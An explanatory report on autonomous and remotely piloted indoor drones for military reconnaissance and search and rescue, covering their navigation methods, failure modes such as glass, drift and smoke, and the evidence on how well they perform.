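# Autonomous Drones Inside Hazardous Buildings: Safety, Human Control and Accountability in Military Reconnaissance and Search and Rescue

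## What these drones are and why they are sent into buildings

An indoor drone is a small aircraft, usually with four rotors, that flies through rooms, corridors and stairwells and shows people outside what is inside. Soldiers use these drones to look for gunmen and explosives before entering a building. Rescue teams have begun to use them after fires, earthquakes and missile strikes to look for survivors and for hazards that could injure the searchers. Models for reconnaissance and rescue carry cameras and other sensors but no weapons.

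Outdoors, most drones hold their position with GPS or a similar satellite system. A roof blocks those signals, and engineers describe a space without usable satellite positioning as "satellite-denied." Walls also weaken the radio link between a drone and its pilot. *AgiPIX* (2026), a paper presenting an open-source inspection drone, adds cramped space and poor lighting to the reasons commercial drones that fly well outdoors have more trouble indoors. Some manufacturers have responded with software that helps pilots fly in these conditions, and a few have built drones that navigate on their own.

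### The machine

These drones are usually quadcopters, which steer by varying the speed of their four rotors and can hover in place. *DECISIVE Benchmarking Data Report sUAS Performance Results from Phase I* (Norton, Ahmadzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes US Army-funded tests of eight small drones in more than 230 trials. The lightest, the FLIR Black Hornet, weighed about 35 grams, and the heaviest, the Flyability Elios 2, weighed about 1.45 kilograms. The other six weighed between roughly 0.4 and 1.2 kilograms.

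Flights are short, and often shorter than the specifications suggest. Norton and colleagues list a flight time of 22 minutes for the Lumenier Nighthawk V3 but report an average of 10 minutes on a full battery. For the Cleo Dronut, the figures are 15 and 9 minutes. Newer models have similar rated flight times. Skydio's *FAQs about R10* gives up to 20 minutes for a 785-gram drone, and BRINC's *LEMUR 2* gives 20 minutes for a 1.5-kilogram one. That time has to cover the flight in, the search and, if the drone is to return, the flight out.

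A colour camera supplies the pictures and a thermal camera picks out warm bodies in the dark. For navigation, many models add lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser light. The Lemur 2's lidar collects more than 570,000 points a second, which software turns into a floor plan. *Autonomy for the World*, from the San Diego defence company Shield AI, describes another approach in the company's Nova 2 quadcopter, which has 15 cameras and an onboard computer of a class usually found in larger machines. A drone's computer uses all this sensor data to continuously calculate the drone's position, speed and orientation, a process engineers call state estimation. This has to happen on board because a drone that relied on a computer outside the building would fail as soon as it lost its radio link.

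A maker's claim that its drone can fly without GPS deserves some caution. The makers of all eight drones in the Army tests claimed this, but one drone, the Teal Golden Eagle, was so unstable indoors that the testers left it out of much of the programme.

### Who chooses the path

Manufacturers call very different drones "autonomous". In this report, a drone is autonomous while it chooses its own path and movements within a task that a person has set. It is remotely piloted while a person steers it continuously, even if pilot-assistance software steadies the hover or stops the drone short of a wall. In both cases, the operator is the person who sets the task, watches the flight and can intervene.

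The Lemur 2 is a remotely piloted drone with software that assists the pilot and makes it easy to fly. Its maker, BRINC, is a Seattle company that sells mainly to police and emergency services. BRINC's founder, Blake Resnick, explained in Police Magazine's *First Look* (2023) that pilots of the two earlier models, from 2019 and 2021, had to stay on the control sticks all the way down a tight hallway. If a Lemur 2 pilot lets go, the drone stops and hovers. It also slows down when its software calculates that a collision is likely, but the pilot still picks every doorway. BRINC's product page prints "autonomous" in large capitals but also describes "pilot assistance systems" that "respect user inputs", and Police Magazine wrote at the launch that the operator keeps complete control.

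Skydio's R10 is a little more autonomous. According to Skydio, it avoids obstacles by itself, even in the dark, and remembers its route so that it can backtrack automatically. A person therefore chooses the path into the building, and the software can retrace it on the way out. A single label for the whole product would not show that one flight can switch back and forth between piloted and automatic control.

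Nova 2 is at the highly autonomous end of the range. Shield AI's *Nova 2* explains that the drone highlights doors and windows, and the operator selects one and draws a box around the area to search. The drone then goes in, explores, builds a map and marks the people it detects, all on its own. Shephard Media's *EPE and Shield AI team up for indoor drones* describes the same procedure from a demonstration at an army robotics show in Australia.

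The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology for the armed forces, gives an older description in *Shield AI — Autonomous Tactical Airborne Drone*. It says Shield AI's quadcopter heads for the unexplored space nearest the entrance, avoids static obstacles, and can pass through doors it had earlier identified as closed. Avoiding only static obstacles is a real limitation in a building where people may be running about.

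A numbered autonomy level reveals little about what a drone can do on its own. Shield AI advertises Nova 2 as "Level 5", a term from the self-driving car industry, where it means that no human driver is ever needed. Norton and colleagues used their own scale, based on how each drone perceives, models, plans and acts. Of the seven drones they scored, three reached level 3, one got a 1 and three got a 0. A drone could score 3 with obstacle avoidance and automatic landing, without being able to search a house unaided. All three drones that scored 0 carried thermal cameras, so advanced sensors don't show that a drone is autonomous either.

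### Two missions

Going through a doorway is dangerous for soldiers because they know nothing about the room, and anyone inside knows exactly where they will appear. In Booz Allen's *Shield AI's Brandon Tseng Discusses AI-Powered Autonomy at Tactical Edge*, Tseng, a former Navy SEAL who co-founded Shield AI, recalls going from room to room as one of the most dangerous missions the SEALs conducted. Before entering, the team wants to know the layout, how many people are inside and where they are, and whether there is any sign of weapons or explosives. With that information, it can choose another entrance, call on the occupants to come out, or stay outside.

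Norton and colleagues turned this task into a standard test. The operator stood away from the room with their back to the doorway. The drone hovered in the middle of the empty room and turned on the spot while the operator read small targets on the walls, floor and ceiling through its camera. Without zoom, the seven drones took between 3.4 and 6.6 minutes and covered between 83% and 100% of the targets. One drone took 12.1 minutes when the operator used its zoom to see finer detail. A person directed every search, and a quick look for a standing man would take less time than a close reading of every surface. Still, reading one room this closely, even without zoom, would use about a third to two-thirds of a ten-minute battery.

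Rescuers also enter buildings they don't know, but the people inside usually want them to come. *TRISTAR* (2026), which describes a low-cost search drone that navigates with a single camera, lists the conditions: dust, smoke or darkness, no satellite positioning, and a layout the team seldom knows in advance. Every extra minute spent searching raises the risk to the people inside and to the rescuers. The need is common, with more than 6,900 fires in residential buildings each year in Romania alone.

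Teams first sent ground robots into rubble after the World Trade Center collapsed in 2001, to inspect the structure and look for victims, according to *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search* (2026). Drones came later, mostly to search wilderness and survey disaster areas from above. Indoors, a drone can fly up a stairwell or over a floor that would not bear a person's weight.

The same equipment often serves both military reconnaissance and search and rescue. In The Washington Post's *Israeli military tech start ups cash in on two years of war* (2026), Balshai, an Israeli robot maker, says he and his employees used their own robots while on military duty to scan booby-trapped buildings and detect noxious gases. When an Iranian missile hit the Soroka Medical Center in June 2025, Balshai fitted the robots with thermal sensors to search the wards for survivors. Israeli special forces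 then adopted those sensors for their own missions.

### The case for sending a machine first

Drones are sent into buildings first because someone or something has to take the first look, and a team can replace a lost drone. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) says that troops who clear rooms without knowing what is inside often die, and so do innocent civilians. Protecting civilians deserves as much weight as protecting troops, since a soldier who knows that a family is behind the door has less reason to come in shooting.

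Advocates have exaggerated this benefit. Airman Magazine's *Battlefield Game Changer*, an article on a US military research programme in fast autonomous flight, carried the promise that soldiers and rescue workers "will never have to go into a building" without knowing what is there. A drone can only show what its sensors detected along its path. How much danger it removes depends on whether the picture is right, whether the team would otherwise have gone in, and how long the search takes. Taking five minutes per room could cancel the benefit in a burning block of flats, but it matters little outside a house with a barricaded gunman, where the police may be ready to wait all night.

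Some sources state confidently that these drones save lives. The Jerusalem Post's *Operation Swords of Iron* reports that under Israeli doctrine a drone scans every space before a force enters. It credits drones and other small aircraft with saving dozens of soldiers, "if not more", but gives no count and no comparison with units that went in without them. Shield AI says that Nova 2 has brought service members home safely, but it gives no figures either. The company also told S&P Global that its quadcopter helped to rescue hostages in Israel on 7 and 8 October 2023.

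*The effect of human-robot interaction on trust, situational awareness, and performance* (Schnieders, Wang and colleagues, 2019) is a study, conducted with a county sheriff's department, of an officer who has to clear a building alone. It covers officers' trust in the drone, their awareness of the situation and their performance. It does not cover deaths or injuries, which could hardly be studied in an exercise.

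No public study shows that indoor drones reduce casualties among soldiers or rescuers. Such a study may not appear for a long time, because armies keep the relevant missions secret and no two buildings are alike enough for a fair comparison. The case for sending a drone in first therefore rests on plausibility. That case is stronger when a person would otherwise have to go through the same doorway than when having a drone is the reason for entering at all.

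### What is in service in 2026

Shield AI's Nova, the best-documented autonomous indoor drone, had been discontinued by December 2025, according to *Shield AI took its drones from the 'Batcave' to the battlefield* (Mathews, 2025). American and allied special forces had flown it in combat since 2018, according to a company statement reported in *Shield AI pushes autonomy industry forward* (Cushman). Israeli forces used it in October 2023 to explore Hamas's tunnels under Gaza. Mathews reports a commercial reason for discontinuing it: co-founder Ryan Tseng said that the Pentagon's budget for quadcopters was relatively small, and the company had turned to a much larger outdoor surveillance aircraft. Nova 2 also had technical problems, for instance with glass, but the company does not blame them for the decision. Units that own Novas may still be flying them.

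XTEND, an Israeli firm, is one of the suppliers still active. Its chief executive, Aviv Shapira, confirmed in Cyprus Mail's *Israeli startups make global plans after key role in war* (2025) that it supplies indoor drones to the Israeli army. EDR Magazine's *XTEND Secures $8.25 Million order, marking continued expansion of Autonomous Drone Programs* (2026) reports that a European defence customer ordered indoor drones and strike systems for delivery this year. The announcement calls them autonomous, but Janes (2021) described the firm's earlier indoor reconnaissance drone, the Xtender, as a tool that lets operators intervene remotely. Another Janes report called XTEND's operating system "human-guided" and the machines that run on it semi-autonomous.

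American police and rescue services can buy the Lemur 2 or the R10. DroneDJ's *Skydio expands drone lineup with indoor R10, long-range F10* (2025) presents the R10 as a drone for first responders. Drone News Africa, a trade site, reports that the original Lemur flew into the wreckage of the collapsed apartment building in Surfside, Florida, and Police Magazine wrote in 2023 that the Lemur 2's thermal camera had already been used to search for survivors of natural disasters. When Skydio launched the R10, it wrote in *Meet the Family of Flying Robots Serving the Needs of Industries* that indoor work fell to "a small number of highly trained pilots", typically in SWAT or crisis response teams.

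Elsewhere the work is at an earlier stage. Swedish and Austrian fire services are still running trials, and UCP Knowledge Network's *Indoor Drone Flights* treats autonomy as a later development. Sampson (2026), in *The US Army goes into the breach*, reports that the US Army has begun to experiment with using drones instead of soldiers to open a way through an enemy's defences. This task, called breaching, is one of the army's deadliest. In urban search, *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search* finds that organisational habits, legal responsibilities and the need for auditable plans have all limited the use of robots.

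No army or rescue service publishes how much of its indoor drone flying is autonomous. The share is probably small, because in most of the indoor drones that soldiers and rescuers are known to use in 2026, a person still chooses the path and software keeps the drone from hitting the walls.

The pressure to hand over the rest comes from the difficulty of keeping a signal inside buildings. Ryan Tseng compares the inside of a concrete structure to a small battlefield under electronic attack, where neither GPS nor communications are assured. BRINC lands one drone inside as a radio relay for the next. Shield AI chose to do without the link, and lists this among Nova 2's selling points. The link carries the pilot's commands, including the order to stop, as well as the video and map. When concrete blocks it, a remotely piloted drone becomes useless, but an autonomous one can keep searching near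 people who may be hurt, frightened or armed. Its operator can neither see what it is doing nor call it back.

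## How a drone finds its way through an unknown building

Once the radio link fails, an autonomous drone must navigate using only its own sensors and computer. State estimation software uses the sensor readings to estimate the drone's position, speed and orientation. Mapping software records which parts of the building are open and which are solid. An exploration program picks the next place to look from, a path planner finds a way there, and a flight controller sets the speed of each rotor. These steps repeat as the drone moves.

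The steps run at different rates. According to Shield AI, Nova 2 computes its state 10 times a second, replans its immediate path 20 times a second and its overall route twice a second. At 2 m/s, it would fly 20 cm between state estimates and a metre between route plans. Each step uses the output of the one before, so an error in position can make the drone hit a wall that the map shows a metre away.

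### Sensing

The sensors turn light, sound and motion into numbers. Most indoor drones carry cameras, a distance sensor such as lidar, and an inertial measurement unit, a chip that measures acceleration and rotation. *UniPilot* (Kulkarni, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2025) describes a package that has all of these and a radar. Its inertial unit delivers 200 readings a second and its lidar 10 scans a second. The package weighs 829 grams with its computer, more than a complete Skydio R10, so the designer of a small drone has to leave something out.

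Distance sensors often fail at close range. Schleich, Quenzel and Behnke (2025), in *Remote Autonomy for Multiple Small Lowcost UAVs in GNSS-denied Search and Rescue*, made DJI consumer drones fly autonomously indoors by running the autonomy software on the remote control. The drones' obstacle sensors have a minimum range of half a metre. They still detected closer objects but overestimated the distance to them, which is more dangerous than underestimating it.

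Glass is harder to detect because lidar and time-of-flight cameras need reflected light, and a pane lets much of the light through or reflects it away at an angle. A time-of-flight camera times infrared light to measure distance across a whole image. *GlassGuard* (2026), a paper on ground robots, says glass results in missed panes and "ghost points", where the readings show an object that isn't there. An ordinary camera does little better, because it mostly captures the scene behind the glass or reflected in it.

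Hopkins, Murali and colleagues (2025) partly solved this problem in *Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots*. When a time-of-flight camera faces a pane almost head-on, a little light reflects straight back and leaves a bright speckle in an otherwise empty patch of the depth image. Their software, which runs on a 280-gram drone, looks for the speckle, uses an ultrasonic rangefinder to discard objects behind the glass, and fills the empty patch with a solid surface.

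The researchers first carried the drone by hand towards a single clear pane. Recall, the share of glass that the software detected, was 96%. When they approached at an angle of 5 degrees, with objects behind the pane, recall fell to 41%. In real buildings, recall was 79% in a room with glass along half its walls, 62% in a hallway with glass on one side, and 50% on a floor with a glass-walled central area. Stickers on the panes and objects just behind them hid the speckle.

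Sound bounces off many surfaces that light passes through. *Saranga* (2026) describes a palm-sized drone that navigates by ultrasound. Its test course had walls of plastic film less than 0.02 mm thick, which even a radar could not detect. But Hopkins and colleagues' rangefinder measures only a single point and becomes less reliable as the angle to the glass increases.

Compasses, which could otherwise give a drone its heading, are unreliable near buildings and reinforced concrete, according to *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025). The paper describes the winning entry in an outdoor competition for flight without satellite positioning.

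### State estimation

In practice, the inertial unit alone is not enough for state estimation. Adding up acceleration over time gives speed, and adding up speed gives position, but the errors add up too. A constant acceleration error *a* produces a position error of ½*at*² after *t* seconds. With an error of 0.1 m/s², about a hundredth of gravity, the position is 5 cm off after one second and 5 m off after ten.

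The drone has to measure its movement against the building. In visual-inertial odometry, software tracks distinctive points, such as the corner of a poster, from one camera frame to the next and works out how the camera must have moved. With lidar, the software finds the shift that best lines up each scan with the earlier ones. Both methods measure movement from one moment to the next, and the small errors in each measurement accumulate into what engineers call drift.

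Drift grows much faster when errors are consistently biased than when they are random. Suppose each estimate is 2 mm off and the drone makes ten a second. After a minute, the drone is 1.2 m off if all the errors point the same way, but typically only about 5 cm off if they point in random directions, because they mostly cancel. Vibration can also increase drift. In the outdoor competition, the winning team's drift rose sharply when the mounts isolating its camera and inertial unit from the frame failed. Only three of the nine teams flew more than 100 m autonomously, and drift kept two of those three from getting beyond their second waypoint.

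The main way to correct drift is loop closure. When the drone returns to a place it has already passed, the software recognises the place, compares the old and new position estimates, and spreads the difference back over the route. Flying back takes extra time. *RAVEN* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured that time with a 1.3-kilogram camera-guided quadcopter that flew at up to 1 m/s. One setting controls how much priority the drone gives to speed over accuracy.

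In an underground car park, the fastest setting took 175 seconds on average and produced a map with a typical error of 0.48 m and badly distorted pillars and walls. The most accurate setting took 242 seconds and cut the error to 0.18 m. In a hallway with plain white walls, increasing the time from 61 to 107 seconds halved the error, from 0.28 to 0.14 m. On a ten-minute battery, the extra 67 seconds in the car park would use about a ninth of the flight time. Loop closure also does not help a drone that enters by one door and leaves by another without crossing its own path.

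A drone's camera has nothing to track on a bare wall. Shi, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Perception-Aware Autonomous Exploration in Feature-Limited Environments*, simulated three 10 by 10 m spaces with different amounts of visual texture and measured how much of each a drone explored before its position error passed 1 m. Their program, which favours textured areas and turns the camera to keep known points in view, covered 91% of the richly textured space but only 33% of the barest one. FUEL, an exploration program that ignores texture, covered 73% and 22% of the same two spaces.

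Shi and colleagues then made six real flights in a room of the same size with mostly black, featureless walls. The mean error was 0.82 m with many textured obstacles in the room and 1.02 m with fewer. An error of a metre, about the width of a doorway, becomes dangerous when the drone relies on an older part of the map, for example to go back through a doorway it passed five minutes earlier. The error does not by itself cause a collision, because the distance sensors measure from the drone's actual position to the wall.

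Lidar works with bare walls but is less reliable in long, uniform corridors. *Degeneracy-Orthogonal Geometric Constraints for LiDAR SLAM* (2026) explains that lidar can measure a drone's sideways position from the walls of a tunnel, but every cross-section has the same shape. A scan taken a metre further on looks like the last one, so the software cannot measure the forward movement, a problem engineers call degeneracy.

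*Learning Wheel Motion Uncertainty for Degeneracy-Aware LiDAR-Inertial Odometry on Quadrupedal Wheel-Legged Robots* (2026) describes a corridor run with a ground robot in which about 61% of the usable lidar frames had at least one direction that the lidar could not measure properly. The paper's full method finished with an error of 0.2 m. Without the part that limits corrections in those directions, the error was 15 m. The full method also measures distance from the turning of the robot's wheels, which a drone cannot do.

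Radar could fill that gap on a drone because it measures speed directly and does not depend on the shape of the walls. When Kulkarni and colleagues added radar to lidar, the computed path changed by only about 6 cm. However, they tested this where lidar already worked, so the result does not show how much radar would help in a corridor where lidar fails.

### Mapping

Mapping software takes the distance readings and the estimated position and fills in a three-dimensional grid of small cells. Nova 2's cells are 5 cm across and those of Chen and colleagues 10 cm. Each cell holds a probability *p* that it contains something solid. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Aware Autonomous Exploration for UAVs in Unknown Indoor Environments*, store this probability in a form called log-odds:

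$$\ell = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Log-odds make updating easy, because the software can simply add new evidence to old. If a single reading, taken alone, would suggest a probability *q* that the cell is solid, the standard update for a cell that started at 50% is:

$$\ell_{\text{new}} = \ell_{\text{old}} + \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

An unexplored cell starts at *p* = 0.5, where the log-odds are 0. Suppose a lidar beam that ends in the cell implies a 70% chance that something solid is there. It adds ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, to the log-odds. A second hit brings the total to 1.69, which converts back to a probability of 84%. If a third beam passes straight through, and this alone would imply a 40% chance, it adds ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41. The probability falls only to 78%, so one bad reading does not remove a wall from the map.

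The same calculation can give the wrong result for glass. Nearly every beam may pass through a clean pane, and each one that does counts as evidence of empty space. Starting from 50%, five such readings lower the probability of an obstacle to 12%, and ten lower it to below 2%. The formula assumes that the errors in different readings are independent, but glass causes the same error every time. If the drone hovers and keeps scanning, the calculated probability keeps falling even though the pane is still there.

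Drift also distorts the map. If the position estimate shifts by 30 cm between two passes, the software records the same wall in two places, and a doorway can appear too narrow or closed. Kulkarni and colleagues warn that drift in large spaces can lead the planner to draw paths through real obstacles. They added a neural network that steers using live depth images instead of the map.

A drone's map can also be quite accurate. In *ResQDrone*, Cella, Biber and colleagues (2025) built a rescue drone that navigates by lidar, partly because cameras can fail in smoke or darkness. When they compared its map with the building plan, most points were about 10 cm off.

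### Choosing where to look next

The exploration program uses the map to choose the drone's next viewpoint, which is a position and a direction to face. Most programs look for frontiers, the boundaries between space the drone has found to be free and space it has not yet observed. For each candidate viewpoint, the program calculates the expected information gain, an estimate of how much unknown space the sensors would reveal from there. It chooses a distant viewpoint over a nearby one only if the distant one is expected to reveal more.

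Nguyen and colleagues count the cells that the sensors would cover from a viewpoint, giving different weights to different kinds of cell. They add a bonus for nearby objects of interest, such as doorways, and divide by the travel time:

$$\text{score} = \frac{G + R}{T}$$

Here *G* is the weighted cell count, *R* the bonus and *T* the time in seconds. Suppose viewpoint A, in a corner of the current room, has a count of 400 and is 2 seconds away. Viewpoint B, near a doorway, has a count of 900 and is 9 seconds away. Without a bonus, A scores 200 and B scores 100, so the drone finishes the room first.

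The bonus shrinks with distance from the object. It equals the object's weight multiplied by (1 − *d*/*r*), where *d* is the distance from the viewpoint to the object and *r* is the radius within which the object counts. Suppose the doorway has a weight of 1,500 and a radius of 5 m, and B is 1 m from it. The bonus is then 1,200, B's score rises to 233, and the drone heads for the doorway. A designer who sets the weights decides whether the drone searches one room thoroughly or looks into many rooms quickly. A team worried about gunmen might want different weights from a team searching for an unconscious child.

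Nguyen and colleagues' program covered between 90% and 94% of the space in three simulated flats. In the largest flat, which was 200 square metres, it reached 90% in 293 seconds, while the older program it was built on reached 83% in 352 seconds. A person could still be in the 10% it missed, for example behind a bed.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University also prioritized doors because they reasoned that people are more likely to be in rooms than in corridors. Williams (2024) reports that their drones find doors in a flattened lidar map and send each other lists of the rooms they have explored, so that no two drones search the same one.

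This step can send the drone somewhere it cannot go or cannot navigate. Cella and colleagues' lidar mapped part of what lay outside the windows, and a drone can mistake unknown space behind a pane for somewhere it can explore. The viewpoint with the most unknown space may also face the barest walls, which give the drone few visual features to navigate by. A strict rule against such views can restrict exploration too much. Shi and colleagues tested one planner that always had to keep enough visual features in view, and it covered less than a quarter of even the richly textured space.

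### Planning the path

The path planner takes the map, the drone's position and the chosen viewpoint, and produces a smooth curve with a speed at every point. It keeps the curve a set distance from anything solid. In Cella and colleagues' system, the drone flies only the first part of the curve before the software plans again, so the path can account for new obstacles.

Doorways are difficult because they may be too narrow for a drone and the safety margin around it. Cella and colleagues tested their drone in a corridor 1.53 m wide with several rooms leading off it. For safety, they set a margin that was too large for the doorways, so the drone explored the corridor but never entered the rooms.

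Schleich and colleagues flew a drone through a door, but the operator first had to switch on a special mode. Their drones normally keep half a metre from obstacles, which leaves no room in most doorways, so this mode turns off sideways obstacle avoidance during the passage. The door was 1.25 m wide, and the software's estimates of its width ranged from 0.78 to 1.38 m, averaging 1.10 m. The drone still passed through the middle because the software kept updating its estimate during the approach. Many doors in homes are narrower, so the same errors would leave less room.

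A drone's planned route can fail if its map is out of date. *Shared Voxel-Map-Based Cooperative Indoor UAV Guidance with a Multi-Agent Soft Actor-Critic Controller* (2026) compared planning methods for two drones in simulated corridors. A\*, a classic route-finding algorithm, succeeded in 55% of runs, partly because map updates were late or noisy and replanning was infrequent. A neural network that also used live depth images succeeded in 90.3%.

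### Moving the motors

The flight controller compares the drone's estimated position and speed with the plan and adjusts the four rotors to reduce the difference. The controller can only be as accurate as the estimate. If the estimated position drifts 50 cm to the left while the drone is hovering, the controller will move the drone 50 cm to the right, even though it was already in the correct place.

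Delay is also a problem. In Schleich and colleagues' system, the drone started moving an average of 496 milliseconds after the ground station sent a command. A drone flying at 1 m/s covers about half a metre in that time. Much of this delay comes from their choice to keep the drone cheap and run the software off the drone.

A drone can sometimes keep navigating after mechanical damage. *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025) describes a quadcopter that flew indoors with one of its four propellers producing no lift. It passed through six waypoints at up to 1 m/s while a person moved obstacles around it. The flight lasted 67 seconds, long enough to get out of many rooms.

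### What went wrong while building Nova 2

Shield AI has published an unusually frank account of the faults its engineers ran into while developing Nova 2. The account is part of a series promoting the company's software, and it gives no crash rate or number of flights. Shield AI has little reason to invent faults in its own product, but it may prefer to write about the ones it solved.

The first Nova had one camera and a flat lidar, which measures distances in a single horizontal slice. It can produce a floor plan but can miss objects above or below the slice, such as a hanging lamp or a table top. For Nova 2, the engineers switched to 15 cameras and a full three-dimensional map. The new computer was ten times as capable, but it had to process 30 to 40 times as much data.

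Early prototypes estimated their state from one colour camera and one depth camera, and this often failed in visually bare places. They also planned only once or twice every ten seconds, so a drone flying at 2 m/s would travel 10 to 20 m between plans, more than the length of most rooms. The engineers spent months moving work to the graphics processor before they reached the rates of 10, 20 and 2 times a second.

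Electric currents inside the drone disturbed its compass and caused heading errors of more than 20 degrees. An uncorrected 20-degree error would put the drone about 3.4 m off line after 10 m (10 × sin 20° ≈ 3.4). If it started in the middle of a corridor 2 m wide, it would reach the wall after about 3 m. The engineers switched off circuits separately to measure the effect of each, and the software then subtracted these effects during flight. Interference from the USB 3.0 cameras and their cables could also drown out the satellite signals that the drone uses outdoors.

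The most troublesome fault was in the storage. Every 80 to 100 seconds, all critical processes stopped for about a second because the fast part of the disk had filled up and needed one or two seconds to move its contents to the slower part. A one-minute test flight might not reveal the fault, but a ten-minute flight would include six or seven pauses. At 2 m/s, a drone travels 2 m without correction during a one-second pause, which could happen just in front of a door frame.

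In extreme desert conditions the processor overheated and slowed down, so the engineers made the software track fewer visual points to keep up. The drone stayed in the air but had less information for estimating its position.

The drone still had trouble with reflections from glass and with long tunnels, where its sensors had too little to measure forward movement against. Shield AI says it dealt with both problems effectively by changing how the drone plans its path. The company gives no figures to support this, and the research on glass and corridors gives reason to doubt it.

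### How research drones perform

Research papers give success rates, though mostly for short obstacle courses. *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a neural network trained in simulation and then tested among poles, plants and boxes. *MinNav* (2026) covers a tiny drone that navigates by the apparent motion of surfaces in its camera image, and *AsterNav* (2026) covers flight in darkness. The table also includes Cella and colleagues' lidar drone, which explored on its own without a set course.

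| System | Where it flew | Flights without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* | Three laboratory courses, 5 to 10 m long | 14 of 17 |
| *MinNav* | Netted hall, 11 by 4.5 m, some obstacles moving | 56 of 80 (successful runs) |
| *AsterNav* | Two indoor obstacle courses | 28 of 30 |
| Cella and colleagues | One room and one corridor | 6 of 6 |

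The perfect score is the weakest evidence in the table, because a drone that crashed on 39% of its flights would still complete six in a row without a collision about one time in twenty. Cella and colleagues' drone also depended on a ground computer connected over Wi-Fi, so it would have failed if the link dropped.

A high score on a short course can also be misleading. A drone with a success rate of 28 in 30 would get through ten such courses in a row only about half the time, if the risk were the same on each. MinNav's 70% success rate is not good enough for use outside the laboratory, according to its developers. The drone flown by the neural network trained in simulation crashed twice on the most crowded course, both times in tight pockets between obstacles, which are common in furnished rooms.

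Test results also depend on how success is defined. In the paper on two drones with a shared map, a real flight counted as a success only if the drone finished its task without a collision, a safety stop or help from a person. If a test counted only collisions, a drone that stopped at the first doorway and never finished its task would pass.

Some tests leave out the hardest step, which is for the drone to work out its own position. *STEM* (2026) describes a search drone that took its position from a motion-capture system, a set of cameras fixed in the laboratory. *Return-to-Home Feasible Micro-Aerial Vehicle Exploration for 3D Gaussian Splatting Reconstruction* (2026) tested in simulation whether a drone could always get back to its starting point, but it used perfect position data and did not model drift, sensor noise or disturbed air. These are reasonable ways to study exploration, but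 they cannot show that a drone would find its way out of a real building.

Kulkarni and colleagues tested their drone in more realistic conditions. It explored part of an underground mine, the dark cargo hold of an oil tanker and an industrial process tank. It had no map in advance and made all its position estimates on board. In the mine it returned to its starting point. These were single missions with a drone built to survive collisions, and the researchers limited its height to 3 m in the hold and the tank. Chen and colleagues flew 33 times, in an arena, the hallway and the car park, but under normal lighting. They write that their system is not meant for places with almost no visual features.

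Shield AI has flown drones in houses damaged by explosions but publishes no figures, and the figures that research teams publish come mostly from places that are easier to fly through.

### Faults in the machine and faults in the building

Better engineering can remove many of the faults described here. A different disk ends the one-second pauses, a faster computer shortens the gaps between plans, and calibration corrects for the drone's own currents. Better mounts reduce vibration, and better close-range sensors would help in doorways. Engineering can only partly solve the heat problem, because a small drone has little room for cooling.

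Glass, bare walls and uniform corridors are part of the building, so the drone has to cope with them. Nova 2 had trouble with glass despite having 15 cameras, because each camera records the view through the pane. Ultrasound can help with glass, lidar with bare walls, and perhaps radar with long corridors, but each extra sensor adds weight and uses power on a drone that may fly for only ten minutes. Software can also compensate by turning the camera towards textured objects or sending the drone back to close a loop, but this uses up flight time too.

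These difficulties often occur together. A modern office floor may have long white corridors, identical doors and glass partitions. The cameras then have little to track, the lidar cannot measure progress along the corridor, and both can miss a glass partition at the end. An operator who can see these features from the street has good reason to expect navigation problems, even if the drone did well in its last test.

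## What smoke, dust, heat and debris do to a flight

Glass, bare walls and long corridors make navigation difficult even in an intact building. A fire or a collapse adds smoke, dust, heat and hanging debris, and often cuts the lighting. Sensors that worked well in the intact building may then fail, sometimes several at once.

COLLARIS2's *Drones in Indoor Missions* (2026), from a European civil protection project, describes two trials of how ordinary drones perform indoors. In Sweden, a fire service south of Stockholm flies a DJI Matrice 4TD, a commercial drone with a lidar and radar module for avoiding obstacles. In Austria, the volunteer fire brigade of Graz University of Technology flies small DJI Avata drones, which a pilot steers using their camera view, and measures radiation inside buildings with a detector.

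COLLARIS2 reports a test in which a drone could search 200 m of smoke-filled railway tunnel "in just seconds". Even if the search took a full minute, the drone averaged more than 3 m/s, while most research drones fly indoors at 1 to 2 m/s. The result is encouraging, but a railway tunnel has a simple shape and few obstacles, and COLLARIS2 does not give the exact time or the number of flights or crashes.

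The trials also showed that automatic obstacle avoidance is unreliable in heavy smoke, so pilots cannot rely on it when the smoke hides the walls from the camera.

### Smoke, dust and darkness

Smoke and dust scatter light. A lidar pulse has to cross the cloud twice, on the way to a wall and on the way back, so the share of the light that survives is:

$$e^{-2\alpha d}$$

Here *d* is the distance to the wall and *α* describes how thick the smoke is. In smoke that halves a beam every metre (*α* = 0.69), a wall 1 m away returns a quarter as much light as it would in clear air. A wall 4 m away returns 1/256 as much, which may be too little for the sensor to detect.

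Particles near the sensor also reflect light straight back, and the mapping software can record them as solid objects in mid-air. A filter can remove these false readings, but if it is too strict it also removes real obstacles. *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022) describes how a Czech-led team had to tune this filter on the search drones it built, working in caves, old industrial buildings and an underground fortress.

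A drone also stirs up dust of its own. To hover, it has to push air downwards, and the speed of that air at the rotors is roughly:

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{mg}{2\rho A}}$$

Here *m* is the drone's mass, *g* is gravity, *ρ* is the density of the air and *A* is the total area the rotors sweep. The ultrasound drone in *Saranga* weighs 460 grams and has four rotors 7.6 cm across, which gives about 10 m/s. Rotors twice as wide would halve the speed, but the drone would fit through fewer gaps.

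Robot teams ran into this problem in a Colorado mine in April 2019 while preparing for the Subterranean Challenge, a contest for underground search robots that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran from 2018 to 2021. *NeBula* (2021), an account by the team CoSTAR, reports that dust in the narrow passages had largely obscured every camera a few minutes into each run and made camera-based state estimation fail.

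Lidar did better. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021) describes a lidar-equipped drone from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, that flew 120 m in a tunnel at the same event, although dust limited its speed. The Czech-led team also found that lidar gave precise positions in severe dust.

Darkness alone is easier to handle, because a drone can carry a lamp. In smoke or dust, the lamp lights up the particles in front of the lens, and the glare can blind the camera. A drone that flies well in a dark basement with clean air may therefore fail if the basement fills with smoke.

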